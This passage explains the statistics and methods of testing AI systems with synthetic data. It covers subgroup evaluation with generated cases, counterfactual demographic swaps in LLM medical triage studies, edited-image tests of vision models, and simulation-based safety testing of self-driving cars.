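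A lower bound can show that a model is too unreliable to use, but showing that it is reliable enough would take an upper bound. The researchers name the lack of an upper bound as a limitation. They also haven't tried OSYN on images or text. OSYN took three hours on the Adult data, compared with a few seconds for the bootstrap.

### Whether a generator adds information

One objection to 3S is that a generator trained on the test set can't add information about the population that isn't already in the test set. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) make this argument about training data in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*. If a developer's data under-represent some group, a generator trained on those data reproduces the problem and, at best, smooths out noise. To improve on the data, the generator needs information about the target population from an outside source, such as another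 hospital's records or a model pre-trained on broader data.

The objection is correct about information, but an estimate can improve without any. The generator adds assumptions, chiefly that the subgroup resembles the rest of the data in ways the generator can learn. These assumptions make the estimate less sensitive to which few people happened to be in the test set, but they pull it away from the truth wherever they are false. Statisticians call the first effect a reduction in variance and the second bias. The typical error combines them:

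typical error = √(bias² + spread²),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated test sets.

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a subgroup is 80%. A score from 20 real cases has no bias and a spread of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 8.9 percentage points. With 200 real cases, the spread is 2.8 points. Suppose also that an estimate from generated cases has a bias of 4 points and a spread of 3, for a typical error of 5 points. Using this estimate instead of the real score would nearly halve the typical error for a tester with 20 real cases, but nearly double it for a tester with 200. The two methods have the same typical error at 64 real cases.

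Van Breugel and colleagues' own results follow this pattern. In one variant of the experiment on racial groups in the Adult data, they trained the generator on the predictive model's training records, which were more numerous than the test records. These are the errors for a gradient boosting model, a common type of predictor for tables:

| Group's share of the data | Approximate number of real test cases | Error using real cases (points) | Error using 3S (points) |
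|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 9% | 190 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 60 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 20 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 20 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

Real data were better for the two largest groups, and 3S was better for the other three. A neural network gave the same ordering. The group size at which the two methods perform equally well depends on the generator's bias. That bias varies with the data, and the tester usually doesn't know it.

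Generating more cases doesn't reduce the bias. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared a disease classifier's results on 16,761 real image slices and the same number of synthetic ones with matching demographics. Accuracy was 99.6% on the real images and 98.7% on the synthetic ones, so the error rate was about three times as high on the synthetic images (1.3% versus 0.4%).

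Bias also makes confidence intervals unreliable. If the tester in the earlier example generates 10,000 cases and treats them as real, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.8 points. With a bias of 4 points and a spread of 3, that interval would contain the true accuracy only about 9% of the time. Even an interval based on several generators that captured the 3-point spread perfectly would contain the true accuracy only about 75% of the time. A survey, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), reports that standard analyses of synthetic data produce severely miscalibrated intervals because they ignore the uncertainty in the generator.

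Kulynych and colleagues' general condition for adding synthetic data to a statistical estimate is that doing so lowers the expected squared error, which is bias squared plus variance. A researcher can't check this directly, because measuring the error would require knowing the true value. For this reason, they criticise proposals to add synthetic patients to small clinical trials. A team can show that the method would have worked on past trials with known results, but can't tell whether it has worked on the current one. Their paper excludes the use of simulated data to evaluate models, but a model's accuracy on a subgroup is also a population average, so the condition applies to 3S too. They favour an estimation procedure that uses real labelled cases to correct for the bias.

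A tester can get some idea of a generator's bias by trying it on a group with plenty of real cases. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) uses 80% of a group's real records as the reference and treats the other 20% as the small sample a tester would normally have. The tester then checks whether the model's score on the small sample or its score on a large synthetic sample is closer to its score on the reference. A good result is some evidence that the generator will work for a truly small group, but not proof, because such a group gives the generator less data to learn from.

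### Borrowing strength without generating anything

Long before generative models, statisticians had methods for reducing variance by accepting some bias. One is shrinkage, which pulls each group's score towards the overall score, most strongly for the groups with the least data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that two shrinkage methods and a regression method gave substantially more accurate subgroup scores than the raw data did. They also outperformed a more complex statistical method that van Breugel and colleagues had compared with 3S. The 3S experiments did not test shrinkage, so the advantage of 3S over the real test data might come more from using data from other groups than from generating realistic synthetic people.

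All such methods carry a risk for groups that really are different. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) shows this in simulated clinical trials of a drug that works for most patients but not for one subgroup. Using only that subgroup's data gave a typical error of 0.20 (on a logarithmic scale) and no bias. Using the whole trial's average gave an error of 0.41, nearly all of it bias, and made the drug look effective in a subgroup it didn't help. Moderate shrinkage, which moves the subgroup's estimate partway toward the average, gave an error of 0.22. That is slightly worse than using the subgroup's data alone, but shrinkage cut the error from 0.40 to 0.27 for whichever subgroup appeared to benefit least.

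Testers are often looking for a group for which the model fails unusually often. If a generator's training data includes only 20 people from that group, the generator may give the group the same relationship between features and outcomes as everyone else, and the model will then appear to work for them. A good score on synthetic data for a small group is therefore weaker evidence than a bad score that the tester can follow up with real cases.

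### Checking synthetic cases against withheld data

Developers can check generated cases by testing whether they resemble real cases of the right kind. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) showed in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* that the usual form of this check is badly biased. They studied methods that create extra examples of a rare class, such as patients with a complication, to give a classifier more balanced training data. The best-known, SMOTE, picks two similar real patients with the complication and creates a synthetic patient whose values lie between theirs.

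The usual check is to find the real patient most similar to each synthetic one and see whether that patient had the complication. The patient nearly always did, because the most similar patient is often one of the two that SMOTE used to make the synthetic one. To remove this bias, Hassanat and colleagues split the real data in half, generate synthetic patients from one half and look for the most similar real patient in the other.

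To find out which check was right, the researchers took datasets with many real examples of the smaller class, hid most of them, ran the generators on what was left and compared the synthetic cases with the hidden ones. The usual check understated the proportion of invalid cases in 96–99% of the combinations of generation method and degree of imbalance, depending on the dataset. On a diabetes dataset, the usual check was off by 59 percentage points on average, and the check with withheld data by under 4.

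"Invalid" here refers only to the probability that a real person with the same features would belong to the majority class. Suppose one patient in 50 has a complication, but 30% of patients with a certain set of features have it. A synthetic patient with those features and the complication counts as 70% invalid, even though the features indicate 15 times the average risk. A real patient with the same features and the complication would get the same score.

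Hassanat and colleagues also ran real minority cases through their check. In the diabetes data, 51% of the real cases were marked invalid, compared with 49% of those from the typical generator. In the road accident data, the figures were 84% and 85%. Generated cases were about as likely to be marked invalid as real ones, which confirmed that the high rates came from the overlap between the two classes.

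A high invalidity score is therefore not necessarily a fault in test data. To measure how many complications a model catches, a tester needs cases that are distributed like real patients with complications, including the many who look like healthy patients. Removing the "invalid" cases would leave mostly obvious ones and make the model look better than it is. For example, an earlier generator from Hassanat's group accepts a synthetic case only if it passes the usual check, and just 31% of its cases in the diabetes data were invalid, well below the figure for real patients. To measure overall accuracy or false alarms, the tester also needs patients without the complication, in realistic proportions.

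The researchers tried 91 methods in training and found none that significantly improved a classifier compared with simple alternatives, such as lowering the score at which it predicts the rare class. This is little evidence about whether generated cases work for testing, where the aim is to measure the classifier's performance rather than improve it.

The need for withheld real data does carry over. Hassanat and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no calculation using only the generated cases and the data they were generated from can establish that the labels are right. If one kind of patient makes up one in 100,000 of the population, a test set of 2,000 has at most a 2% chance of including one. Two populations that differ only in whether these patients have the disease would therefore almost always produce identical test sets. A generator that labelled all such patients as ill would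 label every one of them correctly for one population and incorrectly for the other.

The check with withheld data also needs more real cases than a small subgroup has. When Hassanat and colleagues withheld only 35 real minority cases, the check overstated invalidity by 28 percentage points on the diabetes data and by 53 on a set of spam emails. The bias became negligible at about 134 withheld cases for diabetes and about 900 for spam. If a tester has 50 real cases from a subgroup and trains the generator on half of them, only 25 are left to withhold.

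## Changing one factor at a time

Controlled pairs don't require a generator that reproduces a whole population. The tester takes one case, makes a copy that differs in one factor and runs the system on both. Suppose the lender's model in the earlier example approves an application from a man and rejects the same one from a woman. The change of sex must be the cause if nothing else changed and the model always gives the same output for the same input. Both conditions often fail, so testers have to check them. Even when they hold, the pairs show that the model responds to the change, but not why, as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out.

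### Counting flips

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of applications through the lender's model. The two decisions agree in 940 pairs. In 40 pairs the model approves the man and rejects the woman, and in 20 it does the opposite. The net effect is (40 − 20)/1,000, so the approval rate for women is 2 percentage points lower.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the imbalance. If sex made no difference, each of the 60 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With b flips against women and c against men, the test statistic is

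(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67.

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The standard error of the net effect is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where n is the number of pairs. Here it is 0.77 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

Without pairs, the tester would probably have missed this effect. If 1,000 men and 1,000 different women had applied and the model had approved about half of them, the standard error of the difference would have been 2.2 percentage points, larger than the effect. Matching the precision of the pairs would take about 8,400 applicants of each sex. Most of the extra noise comes from differences in income and credit history, which cancel out within a pair.

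The flip rate, 6% in this example, is harder to interpret. Language models sometimes change their answer when a tester repeats the same prompt. If the lender's model did this 6% of the time, the tester would see about 60 flips even if sex had no effect, but roughly 30 would go each way. Random variation therefore raises the flip rate but leaves the net effect close to zero. To interpret a flip rate, the tester has to know the noise floor, or how often the output changes when the input doesn't. The net effect can mislead too, since a model that favours men for business loans and women for mortgages could flip often and still show no net effect.

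### Rendered and edited images

Rendering gives the tightest control over images. 3DB, a tool that researchers at MIT and Microsoft released in 2021, places 3D models of objects in virtual scenes and lets the user change one setting at a time, such as the camera angle or the background. The software computes each image from a description of the scene, so everything else stays fixed and the correct label comes with the image. However, someone has to build a 3D model of every object, and a classifier may fail on a rendered dog only because the image looks rendered.

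Generative models can instead edit real photographs, which keeps most of the realism but gives up some control. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) used such edits to test whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, give explanations that fit the evidence in the image.

The researchers first ask the model a question about a photograph and then ask for its reasons. In one case the model answered that the sport was rugby because the ball was oval. A language model picks out the concept the explanation relies on, here the oval ball, and writes an instruction for an image editor, which replaces the ball with a round one. When the researchers repeated the question with the edited image, the model still answered "rugby" and still cited the ball's oval shape.

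Before asking again, the software checks the edit. It locates the object to be changed and draws a mask around it, with a small margin. It then aligns the original and edited images and marks every pixel where the colour or local structure has changed noticeably. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it have. Edits that fail get one more attempt. About a fifth of them then pass, and the researchers drop the rest. The remaining tests therefore favour things that image editors can change cleanly.

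The 30% limit is loose. If the ball fills 5% of the picture, the editor could alter another 28% of it, over five times the ball's area, and still pass. A differently coloured rugby ball would also pass, so the mask can't be used to confirm that the editor made the right change. Two people therefore judged 128 edits. The automatic check matched one person's judgement on 115 edits and the other's on 122. The two people agreed on 111.

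A language model then scores each test as 1 if both the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited image, and 0 otherwise. The answer doesn't always have to change: a car without headlights is still a car, so "car" is still correct if the explanation no longer cites the headlights. On 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.60, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. No model scored above 0.43 on the spatial questions. Using a different image editor changed Gemini's score by only about 0.01, but using a different language model as judge lowered it from 0.60 to 0.54, so small differences in score don't reliably show which model is better.

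A low score means the model's answers or explanations often conflict with the edited image. The model may have relied on what it expected to see, or it may have failed to perceive the change. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass shows only that these edits revealed no inconsistency. They also had a model count the axles of vehicles in 48 driving images, and its accuracy fell from 69% on the originals to 34.5% on edited versions. Traces left by the image editor could explain some of that drop.

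*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for such traces. Segmentation models assign a label such as "bus" or "road" to every pixel. Labelling test images by hand is slow, so the researchers edited real photographs without moving any outlines and reused the original labels. One model described the photograph, a language model changed one attribute in the description, and an image generator redrew the picture to match. When editing a single object, they restored the original content outside that object's mask. For the control, they passed each photograph through the generator with its description unchanged.

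| Test images | Average score of 13 models |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.4 |
| Redrawn with no edit | 83.2 |
| Object's colour changed | 80.5 |
| Weather changed | 79.6 |
| Style changed, for example to a sketch | 76.2 |
| Object's material changed | 60.0 |

The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and 100 is perfect. Redrawing alone lowered the score by 1.2 points, so it explains little of the 23-point drop from the unedited redrawings to those with a new material. Yin and colleagues admit that an edit to "wood" may also turn an object brown, but colour edits lowered the score by less than 3 points, so colour is unlikely to explain much of the drop either. A stronger objection is that some labels may no longer be right, since a stone sheep is arguably a statue. The researchers conclude that models are most vulnerable to changes of material, but on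 their second dataset changes of weather and style reduced performance more.

They also moved and shrank objects, which lowered the average by at most 3.3 points on the first dataset.

Their method of removing bad edits could hide some failures. It ignores any pixel where a reference model, trained on real images, has more than twice or less than half its usual error for that kind of object. This removes botched areas, but it can also remove the realistic, difficult areas that the test is meant to find. The researchers also excluded people and animals facing the camera because the generator distorts their faces.

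Yin and colleagues compared their bad-weather edits of street scenes with images from a driving simulator. The edited images were statistically closer to real photographs taken in rain, fog and darkness. This is unsurprising, since they began as real photographs, and their realism doesn't show that only the weather changed.

In medicine, edits can separate a disease from the signs of its treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, so a classifier trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube. RadEdit, a method from Microsoft Research, uses one mask for the region to change and another for the region to preserve. Its developers edited the collapsed lung out of X-rays and left the tube in place. A classifier that had learned to look for the tube still reported a collapsed lung in most of the edited images. This classifier would score well on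 an ordinary test set with few X-rays that show a tube but no collapsed lung.

### Patients who differ only in a name or label

Text is easier to edit exactly. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, made templates a standard way to test language software. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. For example, "Maria was unhappy with the service" and "Emily was unhappy with the service" should get the same sentiment score. In a directional test, the output should move in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review shouldn't make its score more positive. Templates can produce thousands of exact pairs, but their sentences are short and artificial.

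Omar and colleagues (2025) later made similar changes to whole medical cases. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different demographic and social details. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced imaging for patients with high incomes. The clinical details were the same in every version of a case, so they can't account for the differences.

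Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, studied gender in emergency triage, where staff decide which patients are most urgent. They used records from a Boston hospital that include each patient's complaint, vital signs and medication. The records contain no names, so the researchers added a first name typical of the patient's sex and race. They then made a copy of each record with the opposite sex and a new name typical of that sex and the same race, keeping all the clinical details unchanged. They excluded 22 cases, such as pregnancies, where a swap would make no sense, leaving 9,346 pairs. Five language models then rated every patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

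In the table, the ratio is the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did. The flip rate and the ratio together determine the net effect.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio | Net effect against women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
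| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

Nemotron's flip rate was nearly four times Gemini's, yet their net effects were about the same size and in opposite directions. The first four models had similar flip rates but different net effects. For DeepSeek, McNemar's statistic is about 149, so chance can't explain the imbalance. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the confidence intervals for the ratio include 1, the value that would mean no net effect.

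Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat flip rates below 5% as random variation, and concluded that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this conclusion. They removed the name, age and sex, which should have made the two versions of each case identical. Gemini's flip rate dropped to 0.5%, but DeepSeek's was still 11.9%, Mistral's 13.5% and Nemotron's 63.5%. Most of these three models' flips are therefore probably noise, although removing a patient's age may also have made some cases harder to decide. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to exactly 1.00, as expected if noise causes equal numbers of flips in both directions. DeepSeek was biased against women, but its flip rate was poor evidence of that bias.

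Some effects did not show in the averages. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio was 0.80 for patients under 45, meaning more flips went against men, but 1.68 for those aged 65 and over, meaning more went against women. In chest pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

These results don't establish which rating was right. Sex can be relevant to a diagnosis, so a doctor might sometimes have good reason to treat two patients who differ only in sex differently. The researchers also compared the hospital's admission rates for men and women who received the same rating from a model. For DeepSeek, the two rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at any rating. So a model's ratings can be about equally informative for men and women even though swapping a patient's sex changes some of them. The net effects apply only to this mix of cases, in which the most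 urgent patients were nearly three times as common as in the hospital's records.

A later study of pain treatment used stricter controls and found much less bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, some of them in several configurations. They used six cases they had written with help from a language model and 50 written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, identified either by a label or by a name alone. They compared each version with the one for a White man. Their main tests treated each case as one observation, because repeated responses to the same case aren't independent.

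None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the total number of tests. With correction only within each configuration, six remained significant, all showing higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. In the median case, changing the patient's identity altered the answer half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did. In the 50 clinician-written cases, the data rule out average differences of more than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point pain scale. The data are less conclusive about offers of opioids, where a difference of up to 16 percentage points remains possible for at least one comparison.

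A pilot for the study shows how a test can fail to detect bias. The researchers first included the patient's own pain rating in the cases they wrote, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Those answers could not have shown any bias, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports a similar result for three commercial models given the same dental X-rays with different race and sex labels. The labels shifted recommendations by no more than about 6% of one step on a rating scale, but the models' diagnoses agreed with one another hardly more than by chance.

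Results also depend on the prompt. In the triage study, asking models to reason step by step raised the flip rate for four of the five models. DeepSeek's rose from 12% to 57.5%. But *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found ten significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups with a basic prompt and none with step-by-step reasoning. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither supports a general rule, so a hospital would have to test the configuration it plans to use.

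### Edits that change too much

The two cases in a controlled pair may differ in more than the chosen factor, even when they are text. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an experiment that adds a phrase about the patient's circumstances to a case and compares the model's ratings of the altered and original versions. The researchers chose settings that remove random variation and told the models to ignore non-clinical details. But the altered case is also longer than the original, and any added sentence might shift the rating.

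The triage study had a similar problem when Young and Matthews tried to separate the effects of name and gender. Replacing a name with another typical of the same sex and race flipped 18.5% of Gemini's ratings, more than changing the name and gender together did. However, the researchers ran these altered cases through a different hosting service from the originals, and that difference may have caused many of the flips. They used a single service for DeepSeek, so its results were easier to interpret. Changing only the name produced almost equal numbers of flips in each direction, while changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57 against women.

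Testers can add placebo edits, which should not change the model's output. Examples include redrawing a photograph without changing it, replacing a name with another from the same group, or adding a neutral sentence of the same length as the one being tested. If the real edit changes the output no more than the placebo does, the tester has no evidence that the chosen factor matters. When a second factor tends to change along with the first, as colour does with material, the tester can also change the second factor alone to measure its effect.

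It also helps to check the edits themselves, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does for medical questions. A model edits each case by making the smallest realistic change that should lead to a different answer. The researchers count the result as valid only if the edit is plausible, limited in scope, and changes the answer as intended. They reject edits that alter several details, calling them "too dramatic".

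### What a swapped name measures

The other objection is about race, sex and similar attributes. A name can suggest a person's class, age and religion as well as race. In the pain study, one model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men when names were the only cue. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than those for "Greg Baker", but only 0.01 points higher than those for "Todd Walsh". If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they could have mistaken the effect of one name for an effect of race.

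Using many names for each group reduces this problem. Stating the race outright avoids the problem, but a model trained to be careful about race may respond differently to an explicit label than to a name. Young and Matthews cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the apparent bias both depended on the cue.

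The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a more basic objection in 2019. On her view, race isn't a trait that can change while the rest of a person's life stays the same, because where people can live and how institutions treat them are part of what race is. It is then unclear what it would mean for the same applicant to be White. This matters in practice if the lender's model never uses race but penalises applicants from certain neighbourhoods, most of whose residents are Black. Two applications with the same address but different race labels would get the same decision, and the model would pass the test. Similarly, *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that details in a patient's record can trigger bias even without an explicit demographic label.

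One reply is that the test measures the effect of perceived race. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this approach in 2011 for studying human decisions. Decision-makers respond to what they perceive about a person, and an experimenter can change that perception without changing the person. Researchers have long tested employers this way, by sending identical résumés under different names and counting the replies. The approach suits language models particularly well because the tester controls everything the model receives. If the decision changes with the name, and a placebo name doesn't have the same effect, the model is responding to something the name conveys.

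On this reply, an unchanged decision shows only that the cue had no effect in that case, not that the model treats races equally. To find out whether the lender's model disadvantages Black applicants through their addresses, the tester has to compare its decisions and errors for real Black and White applicants. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which an experiment can change separately. A tester could vary the name, the dialect and the neighbourhood in separate sets of pairs and report an effect for each.

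## Simulating rare and dangerous events

Testing with controlled pairs examines the system's output for one input at a time. Driving is harder to test this way because each action changes the system's next input. If a car brakes late for a child, the next camera image shows the child closer, and no fixed set of images could include every view that the car's actions might lead to. Makers of automated vehicles therefore build simulated worlds that respond to the car.

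### Closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the system acts, the simulator updates the world, and the system receives new sensor readings. This repeats until the scenario ends. In an open-loop test, the system receives a recording that it can't affect. The robotaxi company Waymo compares open-loop testing to walking into a video replay in which the other cars don't react to anything the visitor does (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

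Open-loop tests miss errors that build up. Suppose a system steers slightly too far left at every step. In an open-loop test, each new image comes from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so the error never grows. In a closed-loop test, the car drifts into oncoming traffic. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls this weakness of open-loop tests a "causal gap".

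Some simulations respond only partly to the tested car's actions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes one in which the camera images change with those actions, but other road users follow their recorded paths. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind may run into it.

### Where scenarios come from

Testers often start from a recorded drive and change part of it, for example by making another car pull out a second earlier. Software reconstructs the street in three dimensions from the recorded images, so it can show the scene from positions the original car never occupied. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that this works well near the recorded route. Farther away, the images become blurred or contain ghostly duplicates and floating fragments. The method also struggles to add new objects or very different weather.

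Real crashes are another source of scenarios to simulate. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used reconstructed fatal crashes to simulate how Waymo's system would have responded to the other driver's dangerous move. In the 16 conflicts that the system entered, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for a model of an attentive human driver. The sample is small, and because it comes only from crashes that human drivers had, it can't include situations that people handle easily and a machine doesn't.

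Testers can also define a scenario with a few numbers and choose the values themselves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, and Part II reports the results. In one scenario, a car cuts in front of the tested car, and each case is defined by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. The researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a driving dataset to find out which values occur. They graded the cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers had braked in the data. They left out trivial cases and cases that needed harder braking than any in the data.

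Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. They ran every case three times and counted a skill as failed after a single collision. Autoware passed six of the 14. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, but this figure reflects the researchers' choice to include more high-risk cases than real traffic would.

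One simulation-based method certifies a driving skill at 95% confidence if the car passes the tests for it. However, the calculation assumes that a car that avoids a crash in one case will probably also avoid one in similar cases. Another test from the same work found a fault that doesn't fit this assumption, in which the self-driving software Autoware sometimes froze at a roundabout, but only when another car was in a particular position relative to it.

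In adversarial search, an algorithm controls other road users and searches for actions that make the tested system fail. Feng, Sun and colleagues tried this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Every tenth of a second, a neural network chose a lane change or one of 31 levels of acceleration for each of the eight cars nearest the tested one. It received 20 points for causing a crash and none otherwise, and it learned to cause many crashes.

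### Generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and change. It generates new footage in response to a vehicle's actions, so it doesn't need a recording of the street. Waymo announced its own, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce the readings of a Waymo car's sensors. These include camera images and distance measurements from lidar, which uses laser light.

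Waymo's engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can steer the car along a new route through a past drive, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded.
- **Scene layout.** They can place other road users, set the traffic lights or alter the road.
- **Language.** They can type a request for fog or nightfall, or for an entirely invented scene.

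The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples of invented scenes include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo presents such events as ones it had never directly observed, although its fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by then.

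Waymo's announcement gave no measurements of how closely the simulations match reality. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that it had no benchmark results or independent evaluations, and the discussion of simulation in Waymo's August post has none either. Such measurements may be impossible for the strangest events. If no Waymo car has ever encountered an elephant, the company has no lidar recording of one to compare with the generated version.

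Two months after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into a flood. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the car was travelling without passengers on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept the car away but injured nobody, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The recall report doesn't mention simulation, so the accident isn't evidence that the simulated floods were unrealistic. The fault lay in what the car did after detecting the water. A flooded cul-de-sac wouldn't necessarily have exposed this fault, since the recall concerns faster roads.

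Other developers have since published some checks of their own world models. NVIDIA's researchers tested four driving models on the same 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The four models ranked in the same order in both. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three of the four were a single model using four, two or one cameras, and almost any usable simulator should rank those correctly. The comparison also counted crashes only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path, and it used reconstructions instead of real drives. The generated video became less like real footage over 20 seconds, with a standard measure of the difference rising from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five.

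*Beyond the Benchmark* compares a planner's decisions on real images with its decisions on the simulator's versions of them. The planner made the same choice between going and stopping on 99.0% of frames, and the endpoints of its four-second plans differed by a median of 15 centimetres. Both figures summarise all the frames, so they don't show whether the remaining disagreements were concentrated in emergencies. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a company feeding generated scenes to its own driving system, but its realism scores measure how closely the generated video resembles real video, not whether the system makes the same decisions on both.

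Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, argues that a simulator, however realistic, can support a safety case only if the system drives in it as it would in the same situation on a real road. In robotics, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot control programs in a world model and compared the outcomes directly with those on real hardware in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*.

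### Turning staged events into a failure rate

The share of simulated trips that end in failure depends on how often the tester stages each event. Simulating events at their natural frequency avoids this problem but takes too long. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) quotes a rate of 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three, an automated car would have to cover about 240 million miles without a fatal case to show that its rate is lower.

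Importance sampling makes the dangerous event more common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the frequency of scenario x in real driving and q(x) its frequency in the test. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of simulated trips, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on trip i and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of the trip. If the tester makes an event 1,000 times as common as it really is, each failure in that event counts as a thousandth of a failure.

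Suppose a car meets a vehicle driving the wrong way on a motorway once in 100,000 trips, and the system fails in 2% of these encounters. The true failure rate from this event is 0.00001 × 0.02, or 2 in 10 million trips. In the simulator, the tester raises the event to one trip in ten. Running 10,000 trips then gives about 1,000 encounters and 20 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, which is 0.0001, so the estimate is

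20 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 0.0000002,

or 2 in 10 million. To see the same 20 failures on real roads, the tester would need about 100 million trips.

The estimate is still uncertain, because the number of failures could easily have been 15 or 25. A count of 20 has a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 failures in 10 million trips. This interval assumes p is correct. If wrong-way drivers actually appear once in 50,000 trips, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and simulating more trips would not correct the error.

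### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

A simulated drive contains thousands of decisions by other road users, and testers must choose which to change. Earlier work, such as *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), made all the surrounding traffic more aggressive and then corrected the crash rate. Feng and colleagues instead let the other cars drive naturally, except that one car at a time might make a dangerous move at a critical moment. A neural network learned how likely that move should be. Its reward depended on the precision of the reweighted crash rate, so it was not rewarded for causing crashes that added little to the estimate.

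Ordinary reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, failed at the simpler task of causing crashes because the few informative moments were lost among the uneventful ones that make up nearly all driving. Feng and colleagues' "dense" version deletes the uneventful moments from the training data, which were 99.3% of the time steps in that task.

They compared the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30% either way:

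| Setting | Tests with natural traffic | Tests with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
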